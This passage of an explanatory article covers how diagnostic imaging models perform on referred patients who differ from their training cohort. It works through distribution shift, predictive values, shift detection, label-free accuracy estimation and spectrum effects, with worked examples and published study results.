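# Testing a diagnostic imaging model on referred patients who differ from its training cohort

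## Why referred patients differ from the patients a model was trained on

A diagnostic imaging model is a program that uses a medical image, such as an X-ray or CT scan, to estimate the probability that a patient has a particular disease. Developers train it on past patients' images, often thousands of them, each paired with the patient's eventual diagnosis. These patients are the training cohort. Hospitals then use the model on the referral population, the patients whom doctors send for the examination in ordinary practice.

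Training patients usually come from a few hospitals and need fairly complete records to be included, while referred patients arrive by other routes, at other stages of disease, and often after treatment. Any difference between training and use in the images, the diagnoses or the relation between them is called a distribution shift. Such a shift can make a model perform worse than it did in its developers' own tests, or occasionally better. To measure the change, developers and hospitals test the model on an external cohort, which is a group of patients from another place, period or care setting whose data were not used to build or tune the model.

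### From scan to flag

Most current models are neural networks. The network takes in an image as a grid of brightness values and combines them through many layers of arithmetic, using millions of adjustable weights, to produce a score between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the score for each past image with the recorded diagnosis and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the task as estimating P(Y|X), the probability of a diagnosis Y given an image X.

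During training, the network can reduce its error by using any image feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the training cohort. The feature may be a sign of disease, such as a shadow in the lung, or it may be incidental, such as the lettering that one hospital prints in the corner of its films.

The model turns scores into decisions by flagging every patient who scores at or above an operating threshold. With a threshold of 0.30, a patient who scores 0.34 is flagged and one who scores 0.28 isn't. A lower threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. Developers usually choose the threshold using patients from the training hospitals, and the software then applies it at other hospitals, where scores may be higher or lower.

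### How a patient gets into the training data

Suppose a 64-year-old man has been coughing for two months. His family doctor tries antibiotics and, when the cough persists, refers him for a CT scan, which shows a small nodule in his right lung. A specialist takes a biopsy, and a pathologist finds cancer. The biopsy is the reference standard, the test or follow-up used to determine whether a patient has the disease. Because its result was clear, developers searching the hospital's archive a few years later can use his scan.

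Most coughs clear up without a scan, so the patients who do have one are sicker, on the whole, than the patients a family doctor sees. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give this selection by referral as a reason why a model built on hospital patients may be miscalibrated in primary care, where patients tend to be earlier in the disease. Referral criteria also vary between clinics. One clinic may refer patients after three weeks of coughing and another only after an abnormal X-ray.

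Some scans are blurred because the patient moved or breathed. A developer who wants a clean dataset deletes them, but the hospital can't, because the patient still needs a reading. Developers often exclude patients with earlier surgery as well. Someone who has had part of a lung removed has scars, metal clips and displaced anatomy, and leaving such patients out makes the task simpler. But these patients keep coming back to the hospital for follow-up scans.

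Requiring a confirmatory test probably excludes the most patients. Doctors biopsy only what looks suspicious, and Castro and colleagues point out that a dataset of biopsied skin lesions therefore does not represent pigmented lesions in general. If the man's nodule had looked harmless, he would not have had a biopsy, and a developer who required one would have had to leave him out. Statisticians call it partial verification when only some patients receive the reference standard. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a narrative review, notes that gaps in the records are often not random, since they depend on how ill the patient was, which tests were available and what the doctors decided.

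Developers also lack a reliable label for patients whose diagnosis remained unclear. For example, the biopsy needle may have missed the nodule, or the patient may have moved away after the radiologist wrote "probably benign, repeat in six months."

Each exclusion is defensible on its own, since nobody can train a model on a case without a known diagnosis. Together, the exclusions tend to leave good-quality scans of patients with clear diagnoses, but the model in use has to score every patient who is referred. Testing on more patients from the same archive will not expose this problem, because those patients were selected in the same way.

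### Measuring accuracy

The basic measures all come from one table. If a model scores 1,000 patients and 50 of them have the disease, the prevalence (the share with the disease) is 5%.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 45 | 95 |
| **Not flagged** | 5 | 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags (45 of 50, or 90%). Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it doesn't flag (855 of 950, also 90%). Both use the column totals as denominators. A doctor with a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. It uses the total of the top row, so the PPV is 45 of 140, or 32%.

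The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, when the prevalence is 50%. At a prevalence of 5%, the same model's PPV is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. About two out of three flagged patients then don't have the disease, and they may go on to further scans or a biopsy because of the flag. Developers often assemble cohorts with roughly equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, so a PPV from development data can be far too high for a clinic where the disease is rare.

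Two other measures, the AUC and calibration, use the scores themselves. The AUC is the probability that a random diseased patient gets a higher score than a random patient without the disease. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC needs no threshold and doesn't change with prevalence alone, so it is convenient for comparing hospitals. But if every score at a new hospital were half its old value, the AUC would stay the same, even though many diseased patients who used to score above a fixed threshold would now fall below it. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% probability of disease, about 20% have it.

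### Three kinds of shift

P denotes probabilities in the training cohort and Q those in the referral population. As before, X is the image and Y is the diagnosis.

Under **covariate shift**, the mix of images changes (P(X) ≠ Q(X)), but any given image still implies the same chance of disease (P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X)). Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on younger patients and applied to older ones.

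In **prevalence shift**, also called label shift, the disease is more or less common among referred patients than in the training cohort (P(Y) ≠ Q(Y)). But patients with the disease look the same in both groups, as do patients without it (P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y)).

Concept shift occurs when the training cohort and the referred patients have the same distribution of images, P(X) = Q(X), but the probability of a label given an image differs, P(Y|X) ≠ Q(Y|X). This can happen when one hospital counts "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia and another doesn't.

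A shift in disease prevalence alone leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged, because the images of patients with and without the disease look the same as before, but it makes the model's probabilities wrong. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% probability of disease, or odds of 4 to 1, and this is correct for a training cohort with 50% prevalence. At 5% prevalence, the starting odds are 1 to 19 rather than 1 to 1, so the same image implies odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. Developers can correct for this with arithmetic if they know the new prevalence and nothing else has changed.

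Usually more than prevalence has changed. If the referred patients have earlier cancers than the training patients, P(X|Y) differs too, because a small early tumour looks different from a large late one. A change in disease stage is therefore not a pure prevalence shift, even when prevalence changes too, and the arithmetic above won't correct for it. Castro and colleagues call changes in how a disease shows itself in the body "manifestation shift".

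Real differences between hospitals don't fit neatly into these types. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classifies a new scanner as covariate shift, while Butler and colleagues use different imaging equipment as an example of a change in P(X|Y). Either can be right, depending on whether the new images still carry the same information about the disease. Butler and colleagues also say that in healthcare, several components change at once more often than not. In their fictional opening example, investigators try to fix a failing sepsis model by reweighting the training patients to resemble those at a second hospital. This doesn't help because the second hospital's monitors measure the same patient differently, which the investigators could not have learned from the statistics alone. Recalibrating the measurements fixes the problem.

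### Internal, external and prospective testing

In internal testing, developers run the model on patients from the same dataset whom they held back from training. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that both groups therefore share basic characteristics such as hospital, period and ethnicity. An internal test can show that a model has memorised its training images, but it provides little evidence of how the model would perform at a different hospital. It also becomes less trustworthy with reuse. Castro and colleagues warn that developers who return to the same test set while improving a model let information leak from it into training.

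(The vocabulary is a trap. In machine learning, a "validation set" is data for tuning a model during training. In medicine, "validation" means testing the finished model. A paper that reports validation on 5,000 scans could mean either.)

External testing uses patients from a different source than the training cohort, but how different that source is varies a lot. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (October 2026) found external tests in only 40 of 213 studies. Most of the 40 trained on one public dataset and tested on another, which can be as similar as the 2020 and 2021 editions of the same well-known collection. Such a test is very different from testing on a new hospital's referrals. Large pretrained models are also harder to test externally because their developers may already have used the "external" images. For this reason, *Beyond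 Benchmark Scores* (2026), a study of tuberculosis screening on chest X-rays, did not count one model's result as independent external validation.

In prospective testing, investigators fix the model, the threshold and the analysis plan before scoring patients as they arrive. The test therefore includes blurred scans and unclear cases unless someone removes them. Few models have been tested this way. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* reports prospective testing for 33 of the 717 radiology devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by June 2024 and for which documents were available. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* found one prospective study among 40 on unusual and complex fractures.

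### How much accuracy models lose elsewhere

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, knew of no earlier study that had tested whether neural networks for radiology generalize to outside data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. They trained one network on NIH patients, one on Mount Sinai patients and one on both. For testing, they held back 20% of the patients at each of those two sites and used all the Indiana images as an external set. The AUCs for pneumonia were as follows.

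| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Performance was significantly worse on external data than on internal data in three of the five comparisons. The two exceptions were the single-site networks tested on Indiana data. These are weak evidence that the networks performed as well there as on internal data, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence interval around the 0.725 runs from 0.644 to 0.807.

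The network scored 0.931 on images from both hospitals combined, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when the researchers tested it on each hospital separately. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so knowing the hospital makes the diagnosis much easier to guess. A rule that ranked patients by hospital and ignored the image reached 0.861. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images.

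To check that this was the cause, Zech and colleagues drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept overall pneumonia prevalence at 5% while varying how the cases were split between the two. When prevalence was equal, the internal AUC was 0.739 and the Indiana AUC was 0.732. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. This is much stronger evidence than a plain comparison of hospitals, because the researchers controlled the split and changed nothing else.

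The natural differences between the sites were harder to explain. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels differed too, because the Mount Sinai method counted a case as positive even if the radiologist's report only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Prevalence, image appearance and the meaning of the label therefore all differed between the sites at the same time.

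The PPV differed between hospitals even more than the AUC did. With the threshold set for 95% sensitivity, the NIH-trained network had a PPV of 1.5% at NIH and 40.1% at Mount Sinai, so a flagged patient was far more likely to have the disease at Mount Sinai, even though the network ranked patients less well there. These results are more favorable than real use would be, since the researchers reset the threshold for each test set. A hospital that kept the NIH threshold would have had no guarantee of 95% sensitivity.

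Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, examined how common such drops were in 83 studies, covering 86 algorithms, that reported both internal and external results. Performance fell on external data for 70 of the 86 algorithms. For 42 it fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, including 21 that lost 0.10 or more. The breakdown in AuntMinnie's radiology news report *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* implies that 40 algorithms changed by less than 0.05 in either direction and four improved by more.

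Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* reports that the reviewers thought external scores could be misleadingly high when the outside dataset held only very clear cases, and that the algorithm with the largest gain on external data had been tested on a public set of straightforward breast ultrasound images. Gao points out in *Exploring Model Generalizability* that the 83 studies were a small fraction of the 6,018 papers the team reviewed. Nobody knows how the models in the other papers would have performed.

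Yu and colleagues found no association between the size of the drop in performance and any study characteristic, including the size of the development dataset and the number of hospitals that supplied it. This doesn't rule out an effect of patient differences, because papers often don't report them. In a 2026 review of 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products, only 77 gave both demographic details and results by subgroup, according to a summary in Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026).

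Newer reviews tend to report smaller average drops in performance on external data. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) found a median fall in AUC of about 0.03, though from only six studies. *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas* gives pooled AUCs of 0.91 internally and 0.88 externally for models that predict a mutation in certain brain tumours, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* reports three studies of eye melanoma in which external results were about equal to internal ones or higher. In *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, however, external AUCs trended downwards between 2019 and 2026 while internal ones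 rose slightly.

A small average change in performance can hide a large change at a particular hospital. One of the six studies that Suleman and colleagues reviewed tested a model for neck fractures on older trauma patients. Sensitivity was almost unchanged, at 86% compared with 85%, but specificity fell from 94% to 70%, which means five times as many false alarms among patients without a fracture. The study included only 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, so these figures are imprecise. Other models perform well at new hospitals. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) reports on a commercial product that reached 80–86% sensitivity and 93–96% specificity in 1,500 consecutive patients with suspected limb fractures. However, its sensitivity for wrists and hands was 75% at one hospital and 91–94% at the other two.

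A drop in performance can also have little to do with the model. In *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer*, a 2026 study from China, the model's AUC fell from 0.953 on internal patients to about 0.81 on two external groups. The average AUC of five radiologists who rated the same lesions also fell, from 0.919 to 0.751 and 0.670. The external cases were probably harder for anyone to read, or the images were worse, but without the radiologists' results a reader would likely have blamed the model.

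## Comparing the referred patients with the training cohort before diagnoses are known

In the breast ultrasound study, nothing suggested that the external cases were harder until the radiologists' own scores fell. A hospital can look for such differences much earlier, because referral letters, treatment records and the images themselves are available on the day of the scan, while a diagnosis may take months. Comparing this information with the training cohort's shows which patients an external cohort has to include, and sometimes rules a model out before anyone pays for a full test, though it can't prove that a model will work.

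### The intended-use statement

The comparison starts from a written statement of which patients the model is for, who refers them, at what point in their care, and what decision the output will inform. "Detects lung cancer on CT" omits nearly all of this. A usable statement for an invented model might read: "For adults whose family doctor has referred them for a chest CT because of a cough lasting over three weeks, before any biopsy, the model flags scans that a radiologist should read the same day." A hospital can check each part of this statement against its records. The decision matters as much as the patients, because more false alarms are acceptable when a flag only moves a scan up the reading list than when it leads straight to a biopsy.

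The statement also affects how to interpret poor results. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking external validation for the target population* that if developers intend a model only for the kind of hospital that supplied the training cohort, poor results on unusual patients from elsewhere may matter little, especially if software can recognise such patients and withhold the score. If the new hospital will use the model, those patients belong to its intended population, and poor results on them matter as much as poor results on any other patients.

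### A comparison table

Suppose developers trained the model on 2,000 patients from two university hospitals, and a district hospital wants to use it. The district hospital lists the last 1,000 patients who had a chest CT there.

| | Training cohort | Referred patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Referral source** | Chest specialists 85%, family doctors 15% | Family doctors 70%, emergency department 20%, chest specialists 10% |
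| **Indication** | Nodule already seen on X-ray 75%, other 25% | Persistent cough 60%, nodule seen on X-ray 15%, other 25% |
| **Earlier chest surgery or radiotherapy** | 2% | 12% |
| **Stage I (earliest) among patients with cancer** | 20% | 44% |
| **Prevalence of lung cancer** | 50% | 5% |
| **Emphysema or lung scarring** | 20% | 45% |
| **Scanner** | One manufacturer, 1 mm slices | Two manufacturers, 1–3 mm slices |

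Most of this information comes from referral letters and records, and the scanner settings are in the image files. Stage and prevalence depend on diagnoses, so the hospital has to take them from earlier patients whose results are known.

The table shows gaps in the statement. Only 60% of the scans are for a persistent cough, so unless the hospital filters the list, the model will score many patients whom the statement doesn't cover. The statement also doesn't mention earlier treatment. The developers had only about 40 previously treated patients to train on, while 120 of every 1,000 patients scanned at the district hospital have been treated before. Somebody has to decide whether to use the model on these patients.

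The gap in prevalence can be large even when the training cohort contains few cases. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to detect early tumours in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Of the 3,095 training images, 158 (5.1%) showed a tumour. To mimic routine surveillance, the organisers scored the entries at a ratio of 100 normal images to one with a tumour. At that ratio, even a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a PPV of 8%.

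Some evidence suggests that differences of this kind predict poor calibration. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied patients at six hospitals who had had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They built models of recurrence at some hospitals and tested them at others. Calibration tended to be worse when the two groups of patients differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy (1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly). A much simpler measure, the difference in average outcome between the two hospitals, did about as well or better, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.74.

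These models used patient records, not images, and all the comparisons reuse the same six hospitals. Both measures also include outcomes, so a hospital couldn't compute them for patients still waiting for a diagnosis. The result is still a good reason to fill in the prevalence row carefully, even if the only figure available is last year's.

### The membership model

A table compares one trait at a time and can miss differences in how traits combine. Two hospitals may have the same share of patients over 75 and the same share with earlier surgery, but at one of them the patients over 75 are the ones who had surgery. In 2015, Debray and colleagues proposed a way to summarise the overall difference between cohorts, which later authors call a membership model. It predicts which cohort a patient belongs to, not whether the patient has the disease.

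1. Pool the records of both cohorts, keep the traits that both recorded in the same way, and mark each patient as "training" or "referred".
2. Fit a classifier that predicts the mark from the traits. The usual choice is logistic regression, which gives each trait a weight, adds up the weighted traits and converts the sum into a probability.
3. Apply the classifier to patients left out of the fitting, so that chance patterns among the fitted patients don't inflate the result.
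4. Compute the AUC, which here is the probability that a random referred patient gets a higher "referred" score than a random training patient.

An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance at separating the cohorts by these traits. In that case, an external test is close to a repeat of the internal one. An AUC near 1 means the cohorts barely overlap, so good results on the referred patients would be evidence that the imaging model works on a different kind of patient.

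AUC values in between are easy to misread. In the invented example, 12% of referred patients and 2% of training patients have had earlier treatment. Treated patients are six times as common at the new hospital, and the diagnostic model may do badly on every one of them, but a classifier that used only this trait would have an AUC of (0.12 + 0.98) / 2, or 0.55, which looks like almost no difference. A high AUC can also mislead. If one hospital leaves the smoking field blank and the other fills it in, the classifier can separate the cohorts almost perfectly even if the patients are alike. Before drawing any conclusion, it is worth checking which traits the classifier relies on and removing those that differ only because of record-keeping.

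Azizmalayeri and colleagues also object that logistic regression with plain weights can't represent complicated differences, and that it learns whatever best separates two datasets rather than how closely a patient resembles the training cohort. They add that every new hospital needs a new classifier, and that fitting one requires both sets of patient records in one place, which privacy rules can make difficult.

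### Scoring each patient's similarity

Their alternative is to score patients individually with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. Developers train it only on patients from the training cohort, preferably ones they didn't use to build the diagnostic model. It then reconstructs data from similar patients more accurately than data from unfamiliar ones, so the error serves as a measure of dissimilarity. To form groups, Azizmalayeri and colleagues class an external patient as dissimilar if the error is higher than for 90% of training patients. Developers can send the trained autoencoder to each hospital without sharing patient records.

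In a simulation with two traits, the autoencoder's similarity scores fell smoothly with distance from the training data. Logistic regression divided the space with a straight line and sometimes rated distant points as more similar than nearby ones.

The main experiment used the records of 10,693 patients who had received a new heart valve through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. For each hospital, the researchers built a model on data from the other four to predict death within 30 days, then tested it on that hospital's patients. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). At all five hospitals, the error was markedly higher among patients dissimilar to the training patients, which the overall score did not show. When the researchers ranked Hospital 4's patients by dissimilarity, the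 error rose gradually and then jumped in the most dissimilar tenth.

The model did worse at four hospitals than in its internal test. Reweighting the patients to resemble the training cohort shrank or removed the gap at three of them, so differences in the patients probably caused it there. The gap remained at Hospital 5, where mortality was 2.8% even after reweighting, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals. Patients with similar recorded characteristics therefore still had different outcomes.

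One weakness is that the Brier score rises when deaths are more common, even if the predicted risks are exactly right. If every patient in a group has a 3% risk of death and the model predicts 3%, the score is 0.029. At a 6% risk it is 0.056. Some of the extra error among dissimilar patients may therefore be due to more of them dying. The AUC also differed between the groups, however, so the death rate is unlikely to explain all of the extra error. A bigger limitation for imaging is that the model used 15 recorded traits and no images. An autoencoder fitted to scans might well rate a patient as dissimilar because of the scanner.

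### Detecting a shift from images or model outputs

Records are often incomplete, and some differences are visible only in the images, so shift detectors compare a batch of new images with a reference batch from the patients on whom developers validated the model. They use a hypothesis test, which raises an alarm if the observed difference would be very unlikely had both batches come from the same distribution. With the usual setting, about 5% of batches with no shift cause a false alarm.

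In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared three shift detectors on 130,486 photographs of the retina. They trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes), then simulated shifts by changing the mix of patients or of image quality in a new batch of photographs.

One detector was a neural network trained to tell the two batches apart, in effect a membership model for images. Another measured the distance between the batches in learned image features. The last compared the distributions of the grading model's outputs, so it needed no further training.

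The classifier did best overall. With 500 images to learn from and 500 to test on, it detected every simulated shift towards lower-quality images and towards patients with other conditions. When the new images were worse than any in the reference batch, it needed only about 150 images in total. A change in the proportion of men and women was much harder to detect. The classifier detected it 79% of the time with 30,000 training images, and the other two methods failed to detect it.

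How easily a detector notices a shift is a poor guide to how much the shift matters. The grading model's sensitivity for disease that needs referral was 66% in both men and women, so missing the change in the proportion of men and women would have done little harm. Sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, some of them small. It was 82% in patients with other conditions and 58% in those without, while specificity was slightly lower in patients with other conditions (96% against 98%). If a detector had correctly flagged an increase in patients with other conditions, that shift would have improved sensitivity.

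*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) showed, using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, that the shifts a detector can find depend on what it compares. Comparing model outputs worked best for changes in prevalence, as expected, since more disease means more high scores. But it caught fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of men and women on chest X-rays, and about 25% of scanner changes on mammograms with 250 examinations. Comparing image features caught at least 80% of those scanner changes with nearly every feature extractor tested, but missed more than half of the prevalence shifts on average. A detector that combined both comparisons found over 80% of nearly every kind of shift with 1,000 images.

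They then tried to identify the kind of shift. Their method estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs and resamples the reference batch to match it. If the image features no longer differ, the method reports a prevalence shift. If they still differ, it reports a covariate shift, alone or together with a prevalence shift, depending on whether the outputs still differ. With 1,000 images, it correctly identified 95% of pure prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed ones. It can't distinguish a change of patients from a change of scanner.

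That last limitation matters a great deal for referred patients. In the invented example, 50 of 1,000 referred patients have lung cancer. If 44% of those cancers are stage I instead of 20%, 22 patients have an early tumour rather than the 10 expected from the training mix. Only 12 of the 1,000 images differ as a result, each over perhaps a centimetre of lung, whereas a new scanner changes every image from edge to edge. A test that compares the two batches as wholes will almost certainly detect the scanner change and may miss the change in tumours, even though the tumours could reduce sensitivity far more. A classifier trained on the images has the same problem because it can learn to recognise the hospital, as Zech and colleagues' network did.

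Identifying the type of shift could even make predictions worse, because the method assumes that diseased patients look the same in the training cohort and the referred group. If early tumours get lower scores, the method may estimate a lower prevalence of disease. A hospital that then corrected the probabilities for that lower prevalence would reduce the scores of early cancers further.

Neither team tested a change in disease stage or treatment history. Until someone does, a detector that finds no difference is weak evidence that the patients are alike. Comparing patients scanned on the same type of machine removes part of the problem, and the comparison table covers differences that don't show in the images.

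### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

Some methods go further and estimate accuracy from the model's scores alone. The simplest, confidence-based estimation, takes the probabilities at face value. If the model is well calibrated, flagging a patient with a score of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the expected number of true positives and 0.1 to the expected number of false positives. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the general formulas for a probability p and an operating threshold t:

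- expected true positives = the sum of p over cases with p ≥ t
- expected false positives = the sum of 1 − p over the same cases
- expected false negatives = the sum of p over cases with p < t
- expected true negatives = the sum of 1 − p over those cases

If five patients have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5, the model flags the first three. The expected true positives are 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4, and the expected false positives are 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. Among the other two, the expected false negatives are 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the expected true negatives are 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. Expected accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly, is (2.4 + 1.7) / 5, or 82%. Expected sensitivity is 2.4 / (2.4 + 0.3), or about 89%.

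Now suppose that the new hospital sees many small, early tumours to which the model gives low scores. Patients who score 0.2 really have a 50% chance of cancer there, and those who score 0.1 have a 40% chance. The expected false negatives are then 0.9 and the true negatives 1.1, so accuracy is 70% and sensitivity is 73%. The method still gives 82% and 89% because the scores haven't changed. Its estimate is wrong because the model underestimates these patients' risk, which is the problem the hospital wanted to detect.

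Average thresholded confidence doesn't need the probabilities to be accurate in the same way. Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives, so a patient with a 0.1 probability of disease counts as "no disease" with a confidence of 0.9. Suppose the model is correct on 900 of 1,000 labelled images from the training hospitals. The method finds the confidence level that exactly 900 of those images exceed, say 0.72. If 780 of 1,000 unlabelled images at the new hospital exceed 0.72, it estimates an accuracy of 78%. This cut-off is separate from the operating threshold. The method still assumes that a given level of confidence is as reliable at the new hospital as at the old ones. The early tumours would also make this estimate too high, because the model gives wrong answers for them with high confidence.

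In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates with a model that sorts skin lesions into seven types. They trained it on one collection and applied it to seven others from different institutions. Estimates from raw confidence differed from the true accuracy by 20.8 percentage points on average. Average thresholded confidence was off by 8.3 points, and a combination of several methods, calibrated separately for each type of lesion, was off by 3.9.

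An average error of 3.9 points in estimated accuracy would be good enough for many purposes, but accuracy is the easiest measure to estimate and often the least useful. At 5% prevalence, for example, a model that never flags anyone is 95% accurate. Across the skin lesions and two sets of everyday photographs, the combined estimates were off by about 16 points for sensitivity and 24 for PPV. For outlining stroke damage on scans from 12 unfamiliar scanners, they were off by 25.5 points for overlap with the true outlines. Li and colleagues also chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure, and a hospital would have to choose before knowing which one worked.

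The conditions they set for using the method are more of a problem. They designed it for changes in how images are acquired, and they say it works best when the patients come from similar regions and demographics, disease patterns are comparable, and the labels mean the same thing. Referred patients usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

Recalibrating at the training hospital doesn't solve the problem. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from Stanford to recognise a collapsed lung and fluid around the lung. When they tested the networks on a second public collection, the AUCs fell by 7 to 13 points. They also adjusted the networks' confidence with temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number before converting it into a probability, and they chose that number using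 202 Stanford images. On the second collection, the adjustment barely changed the overall calibration error, but it raised the average confidence of wrong answers in all four combinations of network and disease, in one case from 0.72 to 0.76.

Calibration also varied between diseases on the same collection. One network's probabilities were off by about 2 points on average for a collapsed lung and by 18 for fluid, so confidence-based estimates could have looked sound for a collapsed lung but been badly wrong for fluid. Some of this variation may come from the labels, because Zhang and colleagues counted uncertain findings as disease in training but left them out of the test on the second collection, which changed what the label meant.

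Any method that estimates accuracy from unlabelled images must assume something about how confidence relates to correctness at the new hospital, and the unlabelled images can't confirm that assumption. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking the estimate against a small sample with diagnoses. They also recommend a manual review whenever the estimate falls below the required level, the methods disagree strongly, or the estimated prevalence is far from the original. For a hospital with many treated or early-stage patients, a low estimate is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a high one shouldn't replace the labelled test, because the patients the model is most likely to get wrong may not lower the estimate.

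## Disease stage and the mix of conditions in patients without the disease

A model's accuracy can differ between two hospitals even if it works equally well on each kind of patient at both. Early tumours are harder to spot than advanced ones, and a scarred lung is easier to mistake for a cancerous one than a healthy lung is. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on a hospital's case mix, the make-up of its patients by disease stage, other conditions, treatment history, age and similar traits. A spectrum effect is a change in sensitivity or specificity caused by a difference in case mix.

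### Tests that look good on clear-cut patients

Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1978. They warned that a test can look better than it is, both at confirming a disease and at ruling it out, if researchers try it on too narrow a range of patients. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood protein that doctors first hoped would reveal bowel cancer but later found disappointing. Its level is often high in advanced bowel cancer, but it can be normal in early cancer and high in smokers who don't have cancer.

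Researchers get a narrow range of patients when they use a case-control design, in which they separately select people who definitely have the disease and people who definitely don't. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of sources of bias, notes that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the controls "the healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity. The design leaves out people with conditions that resemble the disease, as do many training cohorts for imaging models.

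Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured the effect across 184 studies of 218 tests. Case-control studies overestimated performance about threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from a single group of patients. The threefold figure refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity:

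diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 × 4, or 16. If a case-control study tripled this to 48 and inflated both measures equally, the test would appear to have 87% sensitivity and specificity. That is a smaller error than "threefold" suggests, but the study would still understate the false alarm rate by more than a third. Lijmer and colleagues also found that studies that didn't describe their patients overestimated the ratio by a factor of 1.4, so a paper without this description deserves some suspicion.

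### Averaging over stages and conditions

Simple arithmetic gives the size of a spectrum effect. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of diseased patients at each stage, and Se₁, Se₂ and so on the model's sensitivity at each stage. Every diseased patient is at exactly one stage, so

overall sensitivity = w₁ × Se₁ + w₂ × Se₂ + …

Specificity is the same kind of average over the patients without the disease. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the shares with each condition (including no condition at all), and Sp₁, Sp₂ and so on are the specificities, then

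overall specificity = v₁ × Sp₁ + v₂ × Sp₂ + …

Suppose a model flags 60% of patients with early disease and 95% of those with advanced disease. It leaves 97% of healthy people unflagged, but only 70% of patients with look-alike conditions, such as an infection that resembles a tumour.

| | Training cohort | Referred patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Early share of diseased patients** | 20% | 70% |
| **Overall sensitivity** | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 95% = 88% | 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 95% = 70.5% |
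| **Look-alike share of patients without the disease** | 10% | 60% |
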